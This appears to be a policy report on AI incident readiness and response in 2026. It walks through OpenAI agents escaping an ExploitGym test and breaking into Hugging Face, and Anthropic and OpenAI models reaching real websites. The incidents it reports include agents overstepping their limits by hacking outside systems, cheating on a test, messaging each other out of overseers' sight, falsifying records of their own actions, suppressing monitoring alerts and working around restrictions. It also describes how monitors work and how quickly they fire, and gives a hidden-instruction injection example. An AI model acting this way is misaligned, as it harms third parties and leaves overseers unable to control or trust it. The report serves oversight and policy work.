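Many more governments can watch for AI risks than have shown they can respond to an incident. The low figure for reporting makes this worse, because a response team can't act on an incident it hasn't heard about.

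These figures measure whether arrangements exist and are weak evidence of whether they work. A country could earn the second-highest grade with a short plan, a coordination rule and one exercise. The criteria also assume an answer to the Australian argument, because they count general cybersecurity rules only if the rules explicitly mention AI. A government with an excellent cyber team but no AI plan would get a low grade, possibly lower than one with a weak AI plan. Countries that publish less will also look less prepared. Given these limits, the World Internet Conference is wise not to rank the countries or give them overall scores.

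The figure for cross-border work matters most for the agent in the hospital systems, because the disruption continues if one country shuts down its copies and the other two don't respond. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the chair's statement from a concurrent conference there called for international crisis-management mechanisms. CNAS had recommended that American officials discuss real-time incident response with other countries, including adversaries. A list of duty officers in each capital, with phone numbers tested monthly, would be a cheap first step.

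## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since May. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use software flaws, and went into Hugging Face's systems looking for ways to cheat on it. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, played a smaller part.

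### The timeline

Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. The third column is a judgment made in hindsight, based on the kind of plan O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

| Date | What happened | How a plan could have stopped the run | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8–12 | An agent in training tried to get past its network limits and failed; another left a note asking other agents for a file | Review every failed escape as a near miss | Training continued |
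| May 26 | Agents reached the internet; at about the same time, an internal team noticed some unauthorized internet access | Pause the run after any unauthorized access | The agents kept their access to the service they had used |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network | Stop first and investigate afterwards | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
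| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded a shared internal service, and responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | Keep the tests off until staff had gone through earlier warnings | Staff took the service offline, canceled the agents' passwords and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | The cybersecurity tests were ready to restart | Require an independent reviewer's approval and a sealed test for new ways out | OpenAI restarted them after fixing the known flaws |
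| July 8–13 | Agents got back onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face from July 11 | Stop the run automatically when an agent gets out | OpenAI didn't notice |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown AI agent | Check whether the agent could be OpenAI's | OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Stop the run within minutes | Staff began stopping it about five and a half hours later |
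| July 20–21 | The two companies realized they were investigating the same attack | Too late to prevent the breach | OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |
| August 5–26 | OpenAI gave a conference talk, then published its report alongside one by outside researchers | Too late to prevent the breach | OpenAI announced changes to its incident response |

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, but sources differ on the date. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives July 16, based on OpenAI's conference talk, while the written report gives July 17.

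### The warnings before the breach

On May 26, some agents also created files on Hugging Face itself, using login details that strangers had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July breach. But under the invented company's plan, it would trigger a level 3 response because the agents changed data in an outside system, and the duty lead would have 15 minutes to stop them everywhere.

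That plan would have helped only if the people who saw the problem had known whom to call. OpenAI writes that this kind of behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A researcher who sees a model do something strange during training may well treat it as an interesting result rather than an incident to report.

On June 27, staff got the facts largely right but let the run continue. Their decision is understandable, because hacking is expected in a hacking test, and tracing the alert to ExploitGym gave them an innocent explanation. But that explanation didn't settle whether the agents were attacking the test's targets or the company's own network. A good stopping rule would depend on where the agents are, regardless of what they are trying to do.

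OpenAI's wording also leaves some doubt about who was in charge. The on-call staff "advised" that a stop wasn't required, which suggests the decision may have been someone else's.

The restart on July 7 was probably the best remaining chance to prevent the breach. Responders had fixed the flaw they knew about, but agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight UTC that night. The leaders of the response didn't know that agents had been leaving each other messages in the rebuilt service, although one team had seen this in May and the June responders had described it. If they had known, they might have asked whether the agents would look for another way out. A shared list of past incidents, which someone has to check before approving a restart, would be an easy way to prevent this.

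On June 27, staff had already investigated the alert and confirmed that the activity was real, so the difficulty of picking out important warnings doesn't excuse their failure to stop the agents. It is a fairly good defense for the failed attempt on May 8. Important warnings are always easier to pick out afterwards, and staff would soon ignore a rule that stopped all of the test's tens of thousands of agents at every odd signal.

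Commercial pressure doesn't explain much here either. No customer depended on the test, so stopping it in June would mainly have delayed the researchers. By late August, OpenAI had paused some training of its newest models and was still delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

### What OpenAI says failed

OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, says they "should have". The summary also acknowledges weaknesses in how the company escalated and responded to early signs.

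The company already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and is now adding a procedure for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that goes against a model's instructions or its developer's intentions. The procedure will define which behaviors staff must escalate, how severe each one is, which teams must respond, and who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected parties or approve a restart. Much of this resembles the template that O'Brien and colleagues published three years earlier.

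OpenAI has also connected its monitoring of models' written reasoning to an alarm that can page staff at any hour. The company aims to notify someone within 30 minutes of the worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

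The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 Universal Time. Agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from a company store at 14:43, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. If the 30-minute rule had applied to that alert, and staff had been unable to dismiss it, they would have paused the run by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents reached the store.

The rule might have made less difference in June. Staff could have called the alert a false alarm because they knew that a legitimate test had caused it. An alert with a known cause can still be a real emergency, so the new procedure needs to define a false alarm as an alert where no agent crossed a boundary.

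OpenAI took much longer to stop the model completely than to decide to stop it, even though the model ran on the company's own computers and had no customers to disconnect. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family. OpenAI says it is building a tool that can halt tests across the company by type of task or agent. A contingency plan also needs an up-to-date list of every copy of a model and where it is running.

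OpenAI monitored written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors for the investigation already knowing what the agents had done, so they may be less effective against new kinds of behavior.

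The test itself was partly responsible for the incident. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of its 898 tasks before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. Removing the impossible tasks might have prevented much of the cheating, but a test of maximum ability needs very hard tasks, and researchers can't always tell those from impossible ones. OpenAI also wants to train its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems broken.

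### What the outside researchers could examine

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited the researchers back after their early drafts raised questions about the data. METR accepted no payment, though the researchers used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

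They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and unedited reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had been communicating, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Some recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

Agents falsified parts of the account of their own actions in about 7% of the records the researchers evaluated. All the falsification the researchers saw was small in scale, but incident responders rely on these records to work out what happened. The invented company's plan begins with saving the logs, and should probably also require a second set that the agent can't reach.

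The researchers made no findings on how OpenAI's staff responded. Their scope excluded the company's investigation, its planned improvements, the events during training in May, and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreed period began on June 26, but nearly all the records they reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why staff let the test continue on June 27.

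Wijk and colleagues also couldn't confirm the claims in OpenAI's technical report, which they didn't see before publication. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report except a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

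A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call such a report independent, since OpenAI could edit it and withdraw future access. This goes somewhat too far, because the researchers had a large amount of raw evidence and published findings that made OpenAI look bad. The more serious problem is that OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which left out its managers. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more alarming than the details of the attack.

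### Who learned what, and when

On July 16, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack and said it had reported the intrusion to the police. It did not yet know who was behind it. OpenAI identified itself as the source five days later. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

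The companies connected OpenAI's agents to the attack on Hugging Face partly by chance. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company so it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. A reporting office that received notices from both companies might also have made the connection, but only after OpenAI had noticed something worth reporting.

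OpenAI (2026) published a first account on July 21, one day after making the connection, and described the main model as "pre-release". In an update a week later, the company said the model was an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. This correction matters legally because many duties depend on whether a company is going to release a model. OpenAI also disclosed in the update that agents had used exposed login details to get into accounts on four other services.

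The first account didn't mention the warnings in May and June. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that on July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. Two days later, Delangue called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details so others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. At a security conference on August 5, OpenAI revealed that the agents had been working together. The June 27 decision appeared in the technical report three weeks later.

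The pace of OpenAI's investigation compares well with the EU Code of Practice, which allows 60 days after an incident is resolved for a final report. OpenAI also reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, despite doubts about whether EU rules cover internal models. If the company learned of its models' role on July 20, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach was July 25.

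But OpenAI could largely choose what to tell Americans and when. Platformer pointed out that the company didn't have to make this level of detail public. A coalition of 15 states later demanded more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, but OpenAI never released it.

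### Why California didn't require a report

State officials said the breach fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, as Pho reported. The law's four definitions of a critical safety incident show why.

| What SB 53 covers | How it applies to the breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The law lists autonomous cyberattacks, but this one didn't kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and there is no sign that it did over $1 billion of damage |
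| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception of the developer that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The first three definitions clearly exclude the breach, but the fourth may cover it. Its exception for tests designed to produce deception probably doesn't apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified their records, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control. There is a reasonable case that the incident met the fourth definition, if the models were large enough for the law to cover them.

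OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic grader rather than the people responsible for safety, and that they falsified very little. California's conclusion is defensible, but whether it is right depends on details that only the company had in July. The outside researchers needed three visits to establish some of them.

If the breach had qualified, and OpenAI had discovered it on July 20, the report would have been due on August 4. By July 28, OpenAI had published more than such a report has to contain. Earlier reports would have been more useful. If a law had required companies to report within 15 days whenever an agent in training got onto the internet without permission, OpenAI's report on the events of May 26 would have been due on June 10, a month before the break-in. The office might not have acted on it, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what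 had happened and send it to a senior colleague for approval.

### A model with no release date

OpenAI had not released the main model involved in the breach and never planned to, so a duty triggered by deployment would never have applied to it. California would not have required a transparency report for the model, and OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would probably have left it out too.

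OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol two days before the first break-in, so a duty that began at release would have applied to the version that customers could buy. The agents in the test used the same model with fewer safeguards, to let OpenAI measure its full abilities. In preliminary experiments after the incident, agents were less than one hundredth as likely to attack outside systems when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses in its products. An inspector who tested only the commercial version might have correctly concluded that it was much safer.

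The regular summaries of internal risks that SB 53 requires might have helped. A summary covering April to June could have mentioned the early warnings, but only if its writers knew about them. In early July, even the leaders of OpenAI's incident response didn't know about the agents' message board.

A law could begin the duty to report when an agent gets out of the test environment, so that companies could run as many sealed tests as they liked without reporting anything. There is a good argument for leaving such tests alone, because companies run them to find dangers before the public is exposed and might run fewer if each one involved paperwork. The problem extends beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

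### OpenAI's proposed changes to the law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the previous year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or obtaining confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

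These changes would fix the timing problem, because they would apply to a model that never goes on sale. They might not have prevented the breach, though. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' behavior in May, and a monitoring tool worked as intended in June, but the company failed to act on what it had seen. A monitoring requirement would be much stronger if it also specified when a developer must stop a run and whom it must tell.

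Some people suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, a chief executive who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez, said that OpenAI can absorb the cost but smaller competitors might not be able to. OpenAI says that its new safeguards have required a lot of engineering and computing power. California could reduce the burden on smaller companies by applying the most expensive requirements only to large developers, as it already does with safety frameworks. But a small company whose agents can break into other firms still needs some monitoring, because the harm to the victim doesn't depend on the company's size.

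### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack. According to a POLITICO report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he had already signed a binding agreement with the company when it restructured in 2025. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

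Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he makes two main claims in the complaint. The first is that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta argues that the resulting danger to infrastructure, institutions and the public makes the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights. The second claim is that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive.

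The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta called the breach one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He wants the court to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky practices. These remedies could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

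OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, and said it would keep working with the attorney general's office. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his first point, but they don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. A court could find that several companies had been careless.

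The state's lawsuit over the breach is compatible with its earlier statement that OpenAI had no duty to report it. SB 53's reporting threshold depends mostly on harm that has already occurred, while the nuisance claim also concerns harm that might follow.

OpenAI's own timeline will probably be important evidence for both sides. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and the warnings in May and June support that claim. OpenAI can respond that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand those warnings at the time, which may help it against the claim that it acted "knowingly". That defense would be awkward because it would rely on the company's poor internal communication.

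The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other developers' lawyers will notice that a voluntary disclosure became evidence in a lawsuit, and some may advise their clients to publish less. That risk is one reason for proposals to give legal protection to companies that report early. It isn't a good reason to drop the case, because Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency still hides the full extent of its violations. As of early December, the case had not advanced far, and the claims against OpenAI remained allegations.

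## Three cases of late notice in 2026

Hugging Face noticed that something had broken into its systems. In three other cases in 2026, the affected organization apparently noticed nothing until the AI's developer told it, five weeks to five months after the incident. An OpenAI agent hacked a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 visa applications with the US State Department.

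| | Medicare site | Homicide tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | June 19 | July 18 | One in May, 19 in August |
| Developer detected it | By August 12 | Late September | Late September |
| Developer told the affected body | September 10 | October 7 | October 8 |
| Became public | September 24 | October 9 | October 9 |
| **Event to detection** | Up to 54 days | About 10 weeks | 16–22 weeks for the first, 3–9 for the rest |
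| **Detection to notice** | At least 29 days | 1–2 weeks | 1–2 weeks |
| **Event to notice** | 83 days | 81 days | 130–160 days for the first, 38–68 for the rest |
| **Notice to publication** | 14 days | 2 days | 1 day |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. Some of the other figures are ranges because the available accounts don't give exact days for the visa applications or for Anthropic's discovery of either incident.

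In both Anthropic cases, and probably in OpenAI's, most of the delay came before the developer knew what its model had done. A deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that part of the delay.

### The Medicare site

The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked the Medicare statistics site, run by Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

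OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The size of that review helps explain why detection was slow, but it doesn't explain the four-week delay that followed.

At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. It wrote that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the model saw patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing.

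Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours. Staff found it during a daily check of the inbox on Friday afternoon, began validating it on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the flaw until nine days after the email. Services Australia's security operations center runs around the clock, so a phone call there might have saved a day and a half. A developer's contingency plan should therefore include a way for staff to reach an outside organization quickly.

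*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. He said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). That criticism is fair, but the government caused part of the public's wait. Information Age reports that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to do so. The government has since set up a task force, ordered a rapid review and planned AI safety legislation for 2027.

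### The homicide tip

Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form and indicated it might have information about one of the cases, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic contacted them on October 7. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* also gives that date.

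The police responded that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They also criticized a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The delay was closer to three months.

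Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behavior it disclosed that week to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. That explanation doesn't fit this case very well. If staff ask a model to perform tasks on random live websites, it will probably submit a form sooner or later. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that the recent failures in AI testing came from faulty test environments, and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. In the case of the homicide tip, for example, a copy of the site with no connection to the police would have tested the same skill.

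### The visa applications

Persistence better explains the visa applications. Hoefer writes that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It did this once in May and 19 times in August, and all 20 applications were incomplete.

A State Department official said that the department had processed none of the incomplete forms and that the model had not compromised or hacked its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The White House, by contrast, called the incidents Anthropic had disclosed "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. On the facts made public so far, "fraudulent" seems too strong for incomplete forms from a test that had gone wrong.

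Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), described the real-world impact as minimal and the behavior as significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents the company had reported on July 30 and September 9. But by the end of July, Anthropic knew that models under test had reached real systems, and 19 of the 20 visa applications came after that. The company has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Doing so on July 30 would probably have prevented those 19 applications.

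### Whether any law required notice

Probably none did, although no court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of the three cases.

California's SB 53 was in force throughout, but nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and nothing published about these cases suggests that a model deceived its developer. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may fall below the law's computation threshold. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027. Australia had no law on AI incidents. Its privacy law covers leaks of personal information, and OpenAI says it found no evidence of any.

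The EU rules come closest to covering the Medicare case, because the Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. But OpenAI was using the agent internally and the affected agency was in Australia, so the company could argue that the rules didn't apply.

Even if California's law or the EU rules had applied, the report would have gone to a government office, not to the organization whose system the model had entered. Services Australia could therefore have kept running a vulnerable server even after officials in Brussels had received the report.

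### The task force's demand

The White House set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force shortly before Anthropic came forward. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon.

On October 9 the task force issued a statement, which Curi and colleagues printed in full. The task force said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and quickly remedy any harm. It also told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organizations and the public, and to help anyone harmed. It said all companies must cooperate with law enforcement and add safeguards to prevent a repeat, which the leaders called "not optional".

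*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare effort by the administration to gain more power over AI companies. The demand went further than any of the state laws by requiring notice to the affected organization, but its legal force is doubtful. The task force cited no statute, and Curi and colleagues note that it didn't say what would happen to a company that refused. President Trump had secured an accord with leaders of AI companies in September, but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that he described it only as "morally binding".

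The statement also did not define "immediately" or "incident". If "immediately" means within a day of discovery, Anthropic was at least six days late with both of its notices. The definition of "incident" matters even more. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that leading AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. A company that reported 10,000 events over three months would send the government about 110 a day, and the government could easily miss a visa application among them.

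A reporting process is supposed to settle such questions. The task force held its first official meeting on October 15, adopted a charter and assigned Michael to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that bypass a model's safeguards). The charter started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan reports that the meeting commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers but didn't discuss new laws or rules. The day after the meeting, federal agencies published voluntary advice on incidents. As of early December, the task force doesn't appear to have published the reporting process or any penalties.

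### GovAI's proposals

GovAI published seven recommendations on September 18, six days before the Medicare breach became public and three weeks before Anthropic's disclosures. It wrote them mainly in response to other incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, so these three cases are a fair test of the recommendations.

It recommends that governments:

1. require reports on near misses as well as incidents;
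2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events;
4. require more reliable attribution, meaning a way to trace an agent's actions to whoever is running it;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbor for companies that report early and candidly;
7. make developers plan how to fix each failure, check that they have done so, and share the lessons across the industry.

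The table gives a judgment, made with hindsight, of what each would have changed.

| Proposal | Medicare site | Homicide tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Little, since the agent did get in | A report, though the tip did no damage | A report, though no application went through |
| Training and internal use | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it |
| Independent investigation | Could explain the four-week wait | Unlikely to be serious enough | Possible, because of the repeats |
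| Attribution | Could have identified OpenAI in June | Useful only if somebody checked the spam | Could have exposed the pattern in August |
| Preserved data | OpenAI evidently had the records | Little | Little |
| Safe harbor | Might have shortened the four weeks | Might have saved a few days | Might have saved a few days |
| Fixes and follow-up | Little before the breach | Little before the tip | Might have prevented the August applications |

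The first two proposals would have done the most to create a legal duty. They work best together, because a law that covered internal use but kept California's injury threshold would still not have applied to any of the three cases. The seventh proposal might have prevented misconduct. If someone independent had followed up on Anthropic's July 30 disclosure by asking which other tests still had live internet access, the company might have found the visa test before August.

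These duties would have done less to speed up the notices. If a law had given OpenAI 72 hours from August 12 to tell Services Australia, the agency would have heard by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. For the homicide tip, the same rule would have cut at most about two weeks from a delay of nearly twelve.

The rest of the delay can be shortened only if developers monitor their agents better or the affected organization can identify the source itself. Identifying the source is difficult because an agent that breaks into a server can't be relied on to identify itself honestly. The developer's network would have to add a label that the agent can't control, and the organization would need software that checks for it. A police website could then automatically reject any form from a test agent, so nobody would have to read the spam.

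Monitoring alone isn't enough, though. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12. On August 21, the company asked California to require monitoring, but Services Australia did not hear about the breach until September 10.

### Candor and liability

Company lawyers have good reason to resist stricter reporting. Hoefer points out that a candid report may state what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. That information could help other developers prevent the next incident, but it could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew and when. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already cites one of the company's voluntary disclosures. A company facing a stricter law might therefore file reports that meet every formal requirement but omit anything useful.

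The three cases only partly support this objection. Fear of a lawsuit can't explain why a company was slow to report something it hadn't noticed yet. It could explain some of OpenAI's four-week wait, but so could technical checks or a disagreement over who should write to Australia.

The companies' messages show some signs of caution. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described the breach as a "security vulnerability" that its model had "identified". Someone skimming the email might have mistaken it for a tip from a researcher, although it went on to describe what the model had read and created. Anthropic gave few details and didn't name the organizations involved, but it said this was at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both reasons would still have applied if Anthropic had had legal protection.

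The objection is also much weaker for a first notice than for a full investigation. In August, Services Australia needed to know which server the agent had entered, when, how it got in and what it took. A company can provide all of that without discussing whether its managers ignored a warning. Lawyers are more likely to cut the later account of causes, from which other developers and regulators would learn the most.

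### What safe harbor would cost victims

GovAI proposes a safe harbor to address this problem. In November the White House task force similarly urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The idea is that companies will report sooner and in more detail if they have less to fear from reporting.

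The cost depends on what the law protects the company from. Suppose the invented company's agent steals a supplier's customer list, and the supplier spends $300,000 warning its customers and replacing its passwords.

| What safe harbor does | What it costs the supplier |
|---|---|
| Spares the company a government fine | Nothing directly, though the company has less reason to be careful |
| Keeps the report out of court | The supplier can still sue, but must prove what the company knew without its best evidence |
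| Blocks lawsuits over the incident | The supplier bears the whole $300,000 |

Protecting companies from fines harms victims least, but it may not make companies much more candid, because a lawsuit can cost them far more than a fine. Blocking lawsuits would remove most of a company's fear, but it would prevent victims from suing even though they had no say in the test and often no way of knowing about it.

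A reasonable compromise would protect the company's analysis of what went wrong but leave the underlying logs and messages available to the victim's lawyers. The proposal on preserved data would matter most here, because a supplier that can't use the report would need those records to prove its case.

The law could also withhold protection from any company that doesn't tell the affected organization within 72 hours of discovering the incident. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have qualified for protection in these cases, but OpenAI's lawyers would have had a strong reason to get the email to Services Australia sent by August 15.

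## The US agencies' ten practices of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, a week after the White House demanded that AI companies disclose incidents immediately, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice on preparing for and handling such incidents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CAISSI, NIST's center for advanced AI, did NIST's share of the work.

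Much of the trouble that summer had come from such tests. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations or websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

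The guide's title is somewhat misleading. Philosophers and AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, but the agencies' definition of a "super intelligence" (SI) agent requires only a generative model and software that gives it tools to act with. The invented company's office agent would qualify even if it performed poorly.

### What counts as a control incident

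The agencies define a control incident as significant action that one or more agents take without direction from the operator or an attacker, and that compromises the operator's limits or oversight. The limits can be implicit, so an action can count even if the operator never specifically prohibited it.

A cyberattack targets a computer system or its data, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. One event can be both, as in the Medicare breach, which was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Services Australia. But a control incident needn't involve hacking. The agencies' other examples include agents that move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without permission.

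Suppose the invented company gives its agent a payment card and asks it to compare the prices of three server rental plans. The agent rents a better computer for $4,000 to finish faster. This is a control incident, even though the rental firm's systems worked properly and no data leaked.

Suppose one of the price lists contains hidden instructions for AI agents to place an order, and the agent spends the same $4,000. The agencies would count this as an instructed action, not a control incident, because an attacker directed the purchase. They take the same view of a model that somebody deliberately built with a hidden trigger.

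The two purchases require different repairs. After the hidden-text purchase, engineers need to protect the agent from instructions in outside documents, while after the unprompted one they need to find out why it acted as if it were allowed to spend money. In the first hour, the finance department can see only an unexplained charge, so in both cases staff should start by blocking the card, stopping the agent and saving the logs.

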